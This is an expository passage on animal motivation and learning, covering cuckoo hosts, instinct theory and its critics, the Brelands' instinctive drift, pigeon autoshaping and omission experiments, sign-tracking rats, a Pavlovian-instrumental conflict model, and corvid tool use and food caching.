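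A simplified version of the argument shows how lopsided the costs are. Let a bird have n broods in its life, each with probability p of containing a cuckoo. A bird that feeds every chick raises n(1 − p) broods of its own on average. A bird that learns from its first brood raises none if that brood was a cuckoo. If it wasn't, the bird raises that brood and then, in each later year, either raises its own young or throws out a cuckoo chick. Let b be the benefit of throwing one out, measured in broods. The difference in lifetime success is

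learner − feeder = p(1 − p)(n − 1)(b − 1)

Learning benefits the host only if throwing out a cuckoo chick is worth more than raising a whole brood. By the time the host could throw the cuckoo out, its own chicks are already dead, so the most it can usually gain is time and energy for another breeding attempt.

Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, argues that the assumptions of Lotem's model often fail. The model applies only if recognition is learned, yet in many species first-year birds already reject foreign eggs. The results from the Hungarian warblers support the model more, but they concern eggs rather than chicks. Grim also describes how researchers filmed small Australasian birds of the genus *Gerygone* picking up living bronze-cuckoo chicks in their beaks and dropping them out of the nest. The samples were small, but they disprove any general claim that hosts can't reject chicks.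 Grim's preferred explanation for why hosts seldom do so is that a species that is good at throwing out cuckoo eggs rarely meets a cuckoo chick, so selection has little chance to improve its defenses against chicks.

If Lotem is right about some species, those species are a counterpart in nature to the simulated agents that learned to stop mating. Parents that learned more would leave fewer young, so selection would favor parents that feed whatever begs in the nest. The learning that does occur affects which eggs get parental care, but there is no sign that it weakens the drive to give care.

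### Critics of instinct theory

Wilsson's beavers had never seen a dam, which Lorenz would have taken as good evidence that dam building is innate. Lehrman's 1953 critique explains that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because an animal raised alone still has a body, a floor and objects to handle, and any of these might contribute to the behavior. For pecking in chicks, Lehrman cited the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo's observation that an embryo's heartbeat moves its head up and down inside the egg long before it can peck, so movements before hatching might shape even a chick's first peck.

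In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, Lorenz (1965) shifted the argument to information. He argued that behavior suited to an environment must draw on information about it, which can come from evolution or from the individual's interaction with its surroundings. A chick embryo's heartbeat may help form the pecking movement, but it carries no information about what grain looks like. This is a good answer for behavior that closely fits something the animal has never encountered, but it doesn't show how the behavior develops, which was Lehrman's question.

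The British ethologist Robert Hinde attacked a different part of the theory in 1960. Lorenz had pictured motivation as being like liquid that collects in a tank until the right stimulus opens a valve. This accounted for what he called vacuum activities, in which an animal performs a pattern without a stimulus to release it. A tame insect-eating bird snapped at nonexistent flies, and squirrels raised in metal cages went through the motions of digging holes in the floor, burying nuts and patting down the soil. Hinde objected that nothing in the nervous system corresponds to the liquid, and that the model led to wrong predictions. Animals often stop a behavior because of what they have achieved, as when a bird finishes its nest, rather than because they have performed it enough to drain a tank. Hinde had also found that chaffinches mobbed a stuffed owl less and less, and that their response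 didn't fully recover after a long rest, which should have refilled the tank.

Lorenz defended the tank model as a deliberate simplification. Some behavior does become easier to trigger the longer an animal goes without performing it, whether or not anything builds up inside the animal like liquid in a tank.

George Barlow, an American ethologist, objected to the word "fixed" because careful measurement showed that even stereotyped movements vary between individuals and between performances. In 1968 he proposed "modal action pattern" instead, after the mode, or most common form. The evidence mostly supports him. *Rescheduling Behavioral Subunits of a Fixed Action Pattern*, a study of fruit flies, reports that the older term has fallen into disuse because innate behavior is generally quite plastic. It also names a clear exception, the hormone-driven sequence by which insects shed their old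 skin. The idea of innate patterns was useful even where it overstated their rigidity. Ronacher (2019) recounts in *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* that it led researchers to look for central pattern generators, the nerve circuits that produce the rhythms of cricket and grasshopper songs.

### Rigid movements and rigid wants

Hinde's point about stopping is the most useful of these criticisms for working out what an animal wants. If a finished nest ends the building, the outcome has some control over the behavior. If only performing the movement brings relief, the movement itself may be what the animal wants. The squirrel patting its metal floor and the jays that hid stones could be examples. In such cases a rigid movement and a rigid want would coincide. The two can differ in the goose, since she completes the pull when there is no egg to retrieve, and in the wasp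 a new movement can serve an old want.

Field experiments rarely separate these possibilities, because they nearly always change the stimulus. Lorenz enlarged the egg, Fabre moved the cricket and Wilsson replaced the water with a loudspeaker. Unlike the devaluation experiments with rats, none of these changed how much the animal valued the outcome. They therefore showed what triggers a behavior much more clearly than what the animal was trying to get.

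Even a complete failure to respond is hard to interpret. In the 1950s the biologist Graham Cooch tested ten blue geese in another Canadian colony, and none of them retrieved an egg. Prevett and Prevett point out that many stray eggs lay near the nests there, and suggest that the geese may have grown so used to the sight that they stopped responding to it. They also suggest that a goose may not retrieve eggs until she becomes attached to her nest, around the time she finishes laying, in which case the geese Cooch tested did not yet want the eggs back.

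## Trainers' reports and conditioning experiments: instinct against reward

Animal trainers decide what earns food, so they can arrange for an animal to lose food when it performs a natural behavior and see whether the behavior stops. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, repeatedly found cases where it didn't stop. According to *More Misbehavior of Organisms* (Bihm, Gillaspy and Abbott, 2010), they founded Animal Behavior Enterprises in 1947, a company that trained animals for fairs, businesses, entertainment and the military. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports that they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales.

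They rewarded an animal with food for a simple act and then required it to do more for the next reward. This usually worked. The 1961 paper is about the failures, and the most interesting are cases in which an animal learned a task, performed it well and then got worse.

### Coins, capsules and a toy baseball game

The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to drop coins into a metal box for food. It quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up their planned display of a raccoon with a piggy bank. Raccoons are not stupid animals, and *The problem of raccoon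 intelligence in behaviourist America* (Pettit, 2009) recounts how some psychologists in the early twentieth century saw them as a promising laboratory model of intelligence.

Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for one reward. At first a pig would run back and forth, carrying each coin neatly. Over weeks or months it slowed down, because it kept dropping the coin, pushing it along with its snout and tossing it in the air. In the end the pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins some 6 feet. The Brelands saw the same decline in pig after pig.

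Another exhibit used chickens to deliver toys. A chicken pulled a loop, which sent a plastic capsule rolling down a slide, and then knocked the capsule off the end with a peck or two to earn food. Most chickens soon learned to do this, but about 20 percent began to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. Some did this with more than half of their capsules. This behavior almost always began when the capsules started to roll. Earlier in training, when the capsules lay still on the slide, the chickens had pecked them off correctly.

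A moving ball also disrupted the trained behavior of chickens that played a toy version of baseball. They pulled a loop to swing a bat, and if the ball reached the back fence, they ran to the other end of their cage to eat. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained birds jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction. They had never been able to reach the ball before, and chasing it never brought food.

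The Brelands called this pattern instinctive drift. When a trained act resembles a strong natural behavior, the animal gradually shifts toward that behavior, even if this delays its food or means it gets none. In each case they recognized the behavior as a way of getting food in the wild. Pigs root for food, chickens break open seed pods and kill insects, and raccoons rub and wash crayfish, which may remove the shell.

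The trainers first suspected that the slow pigs weren't hungry enough. But when they made the pigs much hungrier, the rooting grew stronger, until one pig worked so slowly that it didn't earn enough to eat in a day. This rules out laziness and suggests that the pigs weren't just playing with the coins, since we would expect a very hungry animal to play less. Rooting was apparently part of the pigs' feeding behavior, so whatever made them want food more also made them root more.

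### What the cases can establish

The Brelands selected their examples "more or less at random" from a great many failures, so we can't tell from their paper how common instinctive drift is. They don't report how many pigs or raccoons they trained with coins, how many of those animals did well, or any measure of how hungry the pigs were. They also had no comparison animals. If some pigs had carried coins that never led to food, and had not rooted them, we would know that the link with food mattered. Finally, the Brelands identified the instinct only after seeing the behavior, and it is easy to find a natural behavior that resembles almost anything an animal does.

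The Brelands' "dancing chicken" has another possible explanation. They wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half of the birds they tried began to scratch vigorously while they waited, and about another quarter pecked at spots or did something else. The Brelands turned the scratching into an exhibit in which a chicken seemed to start a jukebox and dance to it. A bird might make over 10,000 useless scratches in a three-hour working day. Skinner called such behavior superstition and explained it as an animal repeating whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. The Brelands conceded that this might account for the chicken. It lost no food by scratching, because the feeder operated after 15 seconds anyway. Skinner's explanation works less well for the pigs, whose rooting delayed their food.

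Even a handful of cases can refute claims as sweeping as the ones the Brelands were attacking. They thought behaviorists had tacitly assumed that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species don't matter, and that experimenters can attach any response to any stimulus about equally well. If those assumptions were true, a pig that had carried coins efficiently for weeks should have kept doing so.

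Skinner responded in a 1977 article that the cases were no great surprise. He accepted that inherited behavior sometimes intrudes on learned behavior, but added that human culture also suppresses much of what people inherit. Marian Breland (later Marian Breland Bailey) remembered a less relaxed first reaction. In a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing, she said that many behavior analysts wrongly thought the couple were abandoning operant conditioning, which is training through consequences, and that Skinner "took it that way himself at first". They later made up. In her view, the paper meant only that psychologists had forgotten how to look at what different animals do. She and her second husband, Robert, had made a related complaint in *Misbehavior*, a reply to two other psychologists, where they argued that many behavior analysts had failed to recognize how much species differences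 matter (Bailey and Bailey, 1993).

### Pigeons that peck away their food

Controlled experiments soon produced a simpler kind of misbehavior. In 1968, Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins wanted to know whether pigeons would learn to peck a lit disk, called a key, without the usual step-by-step training. The key lit up and grain followed, whatever the bird did, as Lewon and Domjan (2026) describe in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. Within 160 trials, 68 of the 70 pigeons had pecked the key, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Control birds that saw the light after the grain, or at unrelated times, did not reliably peck.

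Researchers call this procedure autoshaping. A chance pairing of a peck with grain might explain why a pigeon kept pecking, but not why it pecked the first time. The light had come to signal food, and pigeons peck at food. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) points out that pigeons start pecking reliably sooner under autoshaping than when they must peck to be fed.

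David and Harriet Williams then tested pigeons with an omission procedure, in which a response cancels the reward. In their 1969 experiment, the key lit up for six seconds and grain followed only if the pigeon had not pecked it. Ten pigeons had this rule from the start. They never got grain on a trial in which they pecked the lit key, but all ten started pecking and nine persisted. Other pigeons, which had first earned grain by pecking, pecked slightly less often after the rule changed but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

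The psychologist Fred Sheffield had invented the omission procedure to study salivation in dogs. One of his dogs, Vicki, went on salivating through 800 trials in which salivating cancelled her food. That is perhaps less surprising than persistent pecking, because we don't expect a dog to control its saliva. A pigeon pecks with the same muscles it uses to explore and feed, and Skinner's followers had treated pecking as a model case of behavior controlled by its consequences.

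The omission procedure shows that reward does not maintain the pecking, but the pigeons might not have known that their pecks were losing them grain. A bird that never makes that connection is mistaken about cause and effect, not acting against its own judgment. The Brelands' pigs are a better case here because they had carried coins efficiently for weeks and had plainly learned how to earn food quickly. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other, but neither shows that an animal understood exactly what it was losing and persisted anyway.

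In 1986, Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a harder task than withholding a peck. In what he called a looking-glass environment, they had to run away from food to reach it. According to Dayan and colleagues, the chicks could not learn to do this. Running is about as flexible a movement as a chick has, and chicks run away from things that frighten them, but they seem to have been unable to run away from food to get it.

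### Ball bearings and the search for prey

In 1978, Robert Boakes and colleagues reproduced the raccoon's difficulty in the laboratory. They trained rats to drop a ball bearing down a hole for food. Many rats started mouthing the ball, pawing it and pulling it back before they let it go. A steel ball doesn't look or taste much like food, but each time a rat handled one, food soon followed. The ball had therefore become a signal for food, like the pigeon's lit key, and the rats began to treat it as something to eat.

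This explanation makes instinctive drift less mysterious. A trainer who rewards an animal for moving a coin also pairs the coin with food, though the Brelands thought they were only rewarding the act. Lewon and Domjan argue that this happens in all training with rewards, because some object or scene is always present when the animal acts and so comes before the reward. The better the training goes, the more reliably the coin predicts food, and the more strongly the pig should be drawn to root it. That would explain why the pigs got worse after they had learned the task.

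William Timberlake's behavior-systems account tries to predict the form a trained animal's behavior will take, such as pigs rooting their coins while raccoons rub theirs. Timberlake proposed that an animal has an inherited system for feeding, with others for mating, defense and so on. The feeding system has stages in which a rat first searches widely, then chases or seizes something nearby, then handles and eats it. At each stage, the rat is especially sensitive to certain stimuli and ready to respond to them in certain ways. Training engages this system at some point in the sequence. For example, a small object that moves just before food arrives is likely to engage the stage at which a rat seizes prey.

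On this view, an animal's response to a signal for food should depend on what kind of thing the signal is, not just on the food it predicts. Timberlake and Grant tested this in 1975 by using the appearance of a live rat to signal food. Rats approached the signal rat and behaved sociably toward it but did not try to eat it. The form of the response varies in other experiments too. Lewon and Domjan describe one in which a lever slid into the cage shortly before a reward. Rats licked and gnawed the lever when it signaled food, but mostly sniffed and pawed it when it signaled pleasurable electrical stimulation of the brain. In another experiment, rats approached a light that signaled food but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicking sound.

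Timberlake's account can also explain why the Brelands' chickens pecked still capsules correctly but seized rolling ones. It improves on instinctive drift because someone who knows how a species finds food can predict which objects will cause trouble and what the animal will do with them. But researchers can choose from many natural behaviors to explain a result afterward, so the account is convincing only when the prediction comes first.

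A goose that finishes drawing in an egg after the egg has disappeared is performing a fixed movement. In the behavior-systems account, the inherited part of behavior is looser. A pig, for example, can root a coin in many ways and along many routes. The pig learns from experience that the coin matters, but inheritance limits what it is inclined to do with the coin.

### Rats that prefer the signal

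Some animals respond to a signal for reward by approaching and handling it, which is called sign-tracking. Others goal-track, going to where the reward arrives as soon as the signal appears. In the 1930s, the psychologist Karl Zener let dogs move freely while a bell signaled food. Some stepped toward the bell and then backed up to eat, some glanced at it and then stared at the food pan, and others looked back and forth between the two.

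Meyer, Lovic and colleagues measured this variation in 1,878 rats in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (2012). A lever slid into the cage for eight seconds, and then food arrived in a cup, whatever the rat did. The researchers scored each rat from −1, for a rat that dealt only with the cup while the lever was out, to +1, for one that dealt only with the lever. The score averages three comparisons between lever and cup: how many times the rat touched each, on how many trials, and how quickly. After five days, 35 percent scored at least 0.5 and counted as sign-trackers, 30 percent scored −0.5 or less and counted as goal-trackers, and 35 percent fell in between.

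The rats had to learn either response, since a group of 51 rats learned neither when the lever and the food came at unrelated times. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers learned at similar speeds. Rats that grow up isolated are more likely to become sign-trackers, and rats that grow up in complex surroundings are more likely to become goal-trackers.

A rat loses no food by sign-tracking when food arrives regardless, so these results alone don't show whether the rat approaches the lever because it wants the food. Outcome devaluation, which makes the reward unattractive, can help to answer that question. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever that signaled a drop of sugar water. They then let half the rats drink sugar water and immediately injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill.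 The other half received the same injection a day before they drank. Afterward the first group drank far less sugar water than before, and many drank none.

Before that drinking test, all the rats had another session with the lever but no sugar water. The rats with the new aversion pressed the lever more than they had during training. They should have left it alone if they had been going to it because they expected and wanted sugar. Their visits to the place where the sugar water used to arrive tended to fall.

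Morrison and colleagues then split the rats at the middle of the range into those more and those less inclined to sign-track. Almost all the change came from the goal-trackers, which turned away from the delivery point and sometimes pressed the lever more. Sign-trackers with the aversion behaved much like those without it. The more strongly a rat with the aversion had favored the delivery point in training, the more its behavior shifted.

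The labels exaggerate the contrast somewhat. No rat in this experiment dealt only with the lever, and many of the "sign-trackers" would have counted as intermediate by the standard that Meyer and colleagues used. Each group in the final comparison had only 12 rats, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the sign-trackers. The goal-trackers may also have pressed the lever more just because they spent less time at the delivery point. The basic result is still hard to explain away, because the illness that spoiled the rats' appetite for sugar water did not make the lever any less attractive.

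The sign-trackers also kept visiting the delivery point after the sugar had lost its appeal. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the delivery point may have become attractive to them, like the lever. We therefore cannot tell whether an animal is pursuing the outcome from where it goes alone.

*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews evidence that sign-trackers also keep approaching the signal when the reward stops coming, while goal-trackers adjust more readily. Rats respond more strongly to a signal that only sometimes leads to food than to one that always does. In the 1969 experiment, a pigeon that pecked on some trials made a perfectly reliable signal unreliable. If pigeons respond the same way as rats, that may have made the key even harder to resist.

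### A model of the pigeon's conflict

Dayan and colleagues show how an animal can learn exactly what pays and still fail to do it. Their model covers the pigeon that loses its grain by pecking. On each trial the pigeon either withholds its peck and gets a reward of 1, or pecks and gets 0. It keeps three running estimates:

- q<sub>N</sub> is the reward it expects if it withholds (N stands for "no go").
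- q<sub>G</sub> is the reward it expects if it pecks (G stands for "go").
- v is the reward it expects when the key lights up, averaged over whatever it does.

After a trial, the pigeon moves the relevant estimates part of the way toward what it actually received:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate η sets how far each estimate moves. The pigeon updates v on every trial, but it updates q<sub>N</sub> only when it withholds a peck and q<sub>G</sub> only when it pecks. With enough experience, q<sub>N</sub> approaches 1 and q<sub>G</sub> approaches 0, so the pigeon has learned the rule perfectly. The value of v approaches the proportion of trials on which the pigeon withholds a peck, because only those trials bring food.

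If the pigeon relied on these lessons alone, it would nearly always withhold. Dayan and colleagues add a Pavlovian pull toward pecking that is equal to v, so the light becomes harder to resist as it predicts more food. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much this pull counts, and the lessons about what pays get the remaining weight, 1 − ω. The strength of each tendency is then

withhold: (1 − ω)(q<sub>N</sub> − v)

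peck: (1 − ω)(q<sub>G</sub> − v) + ωv

The choice depends on the difference between the two. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the probability of withholding:

p(withhold) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q<sub>N</sub> − q<sub>G</sub>) − ωv])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability, and zero becomes one half. The larger μ is, the more closely the pigeon's choice follows the difference in strength. When μ is zero, the pigeon chooses at random, and when μ is large, it almost always does what it is more strongly inclined to do.

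Once behavior has settled down, q<sub>N</sub> = 1, q<sub>G</sub> = 0 and v equals the probability of withholding, p. The equation becomes

p = σ(μ[(1 − ω) − ωp])

The probability p appears on both sides of the equation because the pigeon's own behavior determines how much food the light predicts. With μ = 5 and ω = 0.2, p = 0.95 approximately solves it, because the bracket is 0.8 − 0.19 = 0.61, five times that is 3.05, and σ(3.05) is about 0.95. The second column below gives the results for three weights, and the third gives the results when food is worth twice as much to the pigeon, which doubles q<sub>N</sub> and v.

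| Weight on the Pavlovian pull (ω) | Probability of withholding | Probability if food is worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | more than 0.99 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

With a weight of 0.8, the pigeon loses its food by pecking on 62 percent of trials, although it has correctly learned that withholding brings food and pecking doesn't. It doesn't peck every time because pecking makes food less likely to follow the light, which makes the light less tempting. Withholding brings the food back and makes the light more tempting again. If the light predicted no food at all, this pigeon would withhold on 73 percent of trials. If the light always predicted food, it would withhold on only 5 percent.

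At a weight of two-thirds, the two tendencies balance when the pigeon withholds half the time, so μ makes no difference at that point.

The third column offers a possible explanation for the Brelands' hungry pigs. Dayan and colleagues did not model hunger, but if it makes food worth more in both parts of the calculation, a hungrier animal does better when the Pavlovian weight is below two-thirds and worse when it is above. The trainers would then have made matters worse by making the pigs hungrier, which normally helps. This explanation requires hunger to strengthen the signal's pull as well as raise the value of the food. Dayan and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much hunger strengthens that pull without new learning. Experiments on salt appetite bear directly on this question.

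The paper also suggests why drift takes time. Early in training, an animal may choose actions by considering their outcomes, so the damage from a Pavlovian response should be obvious and easier to avoid. With practice, habits take over. A habit relies on stored values without considering the outcome, and a Pavlovian response can compete with it on equal terms. If this is right, damage to the brain areas that support habits should reduce misbehavior. The proposal fits the pigs, which worked well for weeks before their performance deteriorated, but the Brelands did not test whether carrying coins had become a habit.

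The model's weights were chosen to illustrate what could happen, not estimated from the pecks of real pigeons. It is also unclear whether animals differ mainly in ω. Heck and colleagues cite recent modeling of sign-trackers in a task where a signal for reward affects a separately learned action. In that work, the sign-trackers were slow to change their estimate of what a signal was worth, but they didn't give signals too much weight. In the pigeon model, slow learning would delay the final balance without altering it.

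### One goal and two ways of pursuing it

Dayan and colleagues model the pigeon as having two systems that both value the same thing, food, rather than separate desires for grain and for pecking. The instrumental system can learn to use any action that brings food closer, including doing nothing. The Pavlovian system has only a few actions, mainly approaching and withdrawing, and it produces them whether or not they help.

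They support this with the ordinary finding that animals will learn to press a lever just to turn on a light that used to come before food, and will also approach the light once it is on. Both systems treat the light as valuable, but one learns how to switch it on while the other moves the animal toward it. The two often work together. If the light is next to the food, approaching the light also brings the animal to the food, and trainers regularly take advantage of this.

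A maze simulation tested instinct against reward. Food lies inside a fence on a grid of 8 by 12 squares, and a light that has come to signal food shines somewhere else. When the Pavlovian pull toward the light has a low weight, the simulated animal reaches the food from almost anywhere. When the weight is high, the animal ends up at the light from almost anywhere. At intermediate weights, the result depends on where the animal starts. If it starts close to the light, it may end up there, even though it knows the way to the food just as well from that starting point.

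In *The Mentality of Apes*, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described something similar in real dogs. He put food on the far side of a bent fence. A dog released at some distance ran around the fence and ate, but a dog released close to the fence ran straight toward the food and got stuck. The dog near the fence still wanted the food, and dogs can run around fences, so being close to the food seems to have strengthened the urge to approach it directly until that urge prevented the detour. Chimpanzees apparently managed the detour from close up, though apes have a comparable difficulty when they must point to the smaller of two piles of food to receive the larger.

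Misbehavior is therefore more direct evidence of rigid responses than of rigid ends. The dog at the fence and the pig with its coin seem to fail because wanting food brings out an action that doesn't work there, though someone who saw only that action might think the animal had lost interest in eating. A cure for misbehavior also need not change what the animal wants. The baseball chickens behaved well again once the Brelands put the cage back, and we have no reason to think they cared any less about moving balls.

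The sign-tracking rats fit this description less well. They kept pressing the lever when they no longer wanted the sugar water it predicted. Meyer and colleagues report that sign-trackers will also learn a new action just to make the lever appear, and do so more readily than goal-trackers. These rats seem to have come to want the lever itself.

Under the model, the rats' behavior can be read more modestly, as acting on an old estimate of the lever's value rather than pursuing a newly acquired rival goal. The model's v is a stored average of past rewards, and it falls only when the animal sees the light again and gets a worse result than it expected. Making sugar water disgusting somewhere else therefore doesn't lower v. Balleine and Dickinson's rats similarly kept working for sucrose until they had tasted it again.

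Even if the rats did come to want the lever for its own sake, they would not have revised a drive through reasoning. The lever became attractive through conditioning, by being repeatedly paired with food, and rats that received the same lever and food at unrelated times never developed the attraction. The rats that kept wanting the lever were also those whose behavior responded least to what had happened to the sugar water.

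## Problem-solving tests in crows, jays and ravens

Raccoons and pigs got worse at tasks that brought out their natural feeding behavior. Corvids, the family that includes crows, jays and ravens, are known for solving problems they would never meet in the wild. This makes them good animals for studying whether working out how to get things ever changes what an animal wants. Most experimenters were testing whether the birds understand tools or think ahead, and they nearly always used food as the reward. Their results can still show whether a bird changed what it wanted, or only how and when it got it.

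### Hooks made of wire and wood

New Caledonian crows live on islands in the South Pacific and use sticks to get food out of holes. In 2002, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik reported in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* that a captive female called Betty had made a hook out of wire. She and a male had a choice of hooked and straight wire for lifting a small bucket of meat out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one and lifted the bucket with it. Her only earlier experience of bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year before.

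The researchers then offered only straight wire. They counted a trial as valid only if one of the birds got the meat. Betty made a hook and got the meat in nine of the ten valid trials. In seven other trials, a bird dropped the wire into the pipe and couldn't get it back, so Betty succeeded in nine of 17 trials overall. She almost always tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds on average, before bending it.

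Wild crows also bend their tools. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes 18 wild-caught crows that made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the birds deliberately bent the shaft, and one did it as Betty had, by wedging the stick upright in a hole and pulling it sideways. Betty was taken from the wild as a young bird, so she may have known how to bend sticks long before she saw wire. Rutz and colleagues point out that the original experiment needed a control task in which straight wire worked. If Betty had bent the wire anyway, her behavior would have looked more like a habit, as when a jay hides stones, than like a solution to the problem.

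Later tests with aluminum strips make it less likely that Betty was following a fixed bending routine. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), she had to straighten some strips before they would work, and she did so in four of five trials.

The crows' interest in sticks starts early. For *Development of tool use in New Caledonian crows* (2006), Kenward, Rutz and colleagues hand-reared four chicks, one of them Betty's daughter. Two regularly watched their human foster parent fish meat out of holes with a twig, while the other two never saw anyone use a tool. All four began using twigs to get food at similar ages. One of the untutored birds also promptly cut working tools from the barbed leaves of pandanus, a tropical plant, as some wild crows do.

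Demonstrations made the tutored chicks handle twigs and poke them into things more often. But all the chicks went through stereotyped versions of the movements before they got food with a twig. If food had taught them to handle twigs, the handling should have become common only after it got them food. They seem to have inherited an inclination to do things with sticks, and then learned to do them well. The inheritance has limits, though, because captive adults that are good with sticks but have never made pandanus tools don't make them when given the leaves, according to the 2025 review *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*. That is hard to reconcile with the untutored chick's quick success.

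Von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018) describe a better case of invention in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*. They gave eight wild-caught crows a transparent box with food inside, along with hollow and solid pieces that were all too short to reach it. Four crows pushed a solid piece into a hollow one and used the longer tool to get the food, after handling the pieces for less than six minutes in total. The other four kept poking with single pieces. One of the successful birds, Mango, later built tools of three and four pieces when two wouldn't reach.

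The experimenters also tested whether the crows simply liked putting pieces together. They alternated between food that only a combined tool could reach and food that a single piece could reach, with 12 trials of each kind. The four builders began with a combined tool in 79 percent of trials when they needed one, and in 29 percent when they didn't. All four built more often when they needed to, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of them. So the position of the food largely determined whether they built. The unnecessary building could have been a habit, since the birds had repeatedly got food with combined tools by then, or they may have found building itself rewarding.

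### Do crows enjoy using tools?

McCoy, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Behave Optimistically after Using Tools*, directly tested whether crows get anything from using a tool beyond the food it brings. Fifteen wild crows, kept temporarily in an aviary, learned that a box held three cubes of meat when it was on one side of a table and a quarter of a cube when it was on the other. They reached the box in about 4 seconds on average when it was on the better side and about 25 seconds when it was on the worse side. The experimenters then put the box in the middle, where the crows couldn't know how much meat it held. Animals of many species approach an ambiguous object faster when recent events have gone well for them, so a fast approach suggests a good mood.

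Just before this test, each crow took meat out of an apparatus, using a stick in one condition and its beak in another. The amount of meat was the same in both. The crows approached the middle box faster after using the stick. The Bayes factor was 28.7, which means the data were about 29 times more likely if the conditions differed than if they didn't.

Using a stick takes more work than using a beak, and food may be more pleasing after hard work. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared crows that picked up four small pieces of meat from one spot with crows that had to travel to four places for them. The extra work made the crows slower to approach the middle box (Bayes factor 7.6). This counts against effort as the explanation, although flying between dishes is a different kind of effort from probing with a stick. The researchers also note that they tested only one ambiguous position,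 while many studies use three to check that the animals understand the middle positions as intended.

If the crows do enjoy using tools, they value a means for its own sake, much as Singh and colleagues' simulated agents valued drinking. McCoy and colleagues think the enjoyment evolved because it encouraged crows to use tools. Two facts support this view: species that use tools handle objects without reward more than their close relatives do, and the hand-reared chicks played with twigs before twigs had brought them any reward.

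But the fifteen crows came from the wild, and had probably used sticks to get food for much of their lives. Sticks could have become attractive to them through conditioning, as the lever did for sign-tracking rats. Neither an inherited pleasure nor a conditioned one would be a want that a crow acquired by thinking, but repeating the experiment with young crows that had never used a tool to get food would help to tell the two apart.

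### Jays that hide food for tomorrow

Jays make a better test because hiding food has an obvious future use. Scrub-jays seem to have separate motives for eating and hiding food, but current appetite affects both. When Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson fed jays powdered peanuts, which a bird can't hide, the jays then hid fewer whole peanuts. This result fits the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can act for a need they don't feel at the time.

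In 2007, Raby and colleagues tested whether scrub-jays would store food for the next morning. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. Each jay spent six mornings in one or the other of two compartments. One always had food during the first two hours, and the other never did. On the sixth evening, the jay could hide food in both for the first time. According to the 2026 review *Time in mind*, the eight jays hid an average of about 16 items in the compartment without breakfast and about 5 in the other. In a second experiment, each compartment provided a different food, and the jays preferred to hide in each compartment the food it lacked.

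The jays got only one chance to hide food, so they couldn't have learned from digging it up which place was better. But the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that they might tend to hide a food where they haven't come across it before. This would spread their supplies evenly without the jays planning for the next day.

Amodio and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with another species, Eurasian jays. They used three compartments and changed from day to day which one a bird could enter and what it found there. A bird planning for the next few days would therefore hide food in different places from a bird spreading it out. In their second experiment, six birds got one hiding session each. The analysis gave a probability of 0.72 that the birds treated all compartments alike, 0.16 that they spread food out, and 0.002 that they planned. This evidence is weak, since one bird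 hid only two items. The changing schedule may also have been too difficult, and each visit lasted 15 minutes, compared with two hours for Raby's scrub-jays. However, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that the breakfast result did not replicate in Canada jays either.

Two other experiments, by Correia and colleagues with scrub-jays in 2007 and by Cheke and Clayton with Eurasian jays in 2012, tested whether jays hide the food they want now or the food they will want later. Each jay ate its fill of one food, temporarily losing interest in it, and could then hide that food and another. Before recovering what it had hidden, it ate its fill of the other food. A jay that planned ahead would therefore hide the food it was tired of. The researchers reported that jays came to do this.

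Reviewers disagree about what that means. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, calls it clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, while acknowledging that critics see no true foresight in it. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that the birds in the scrub-jay experiment did not actually prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. Memory could also explain the behavior. A jay that digs up a peanut and enjoys it may remember hiding it, and this may make it more likely to hide peanuts next time. The jays had several hiding sessions, so they could have learned in this way. The simulated jays of Brea and colleagues show how far such learning can go without representing the future.

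If the planning explanation is right, a jay that is tired of peanuts hides them because it will want them tomorrow. It would be acting for an appetite it doesn't have at the moment, and in Sterelny's terms it would have a preference as well as drives. But the jay is only full, and its taste for peanuts has not changed.

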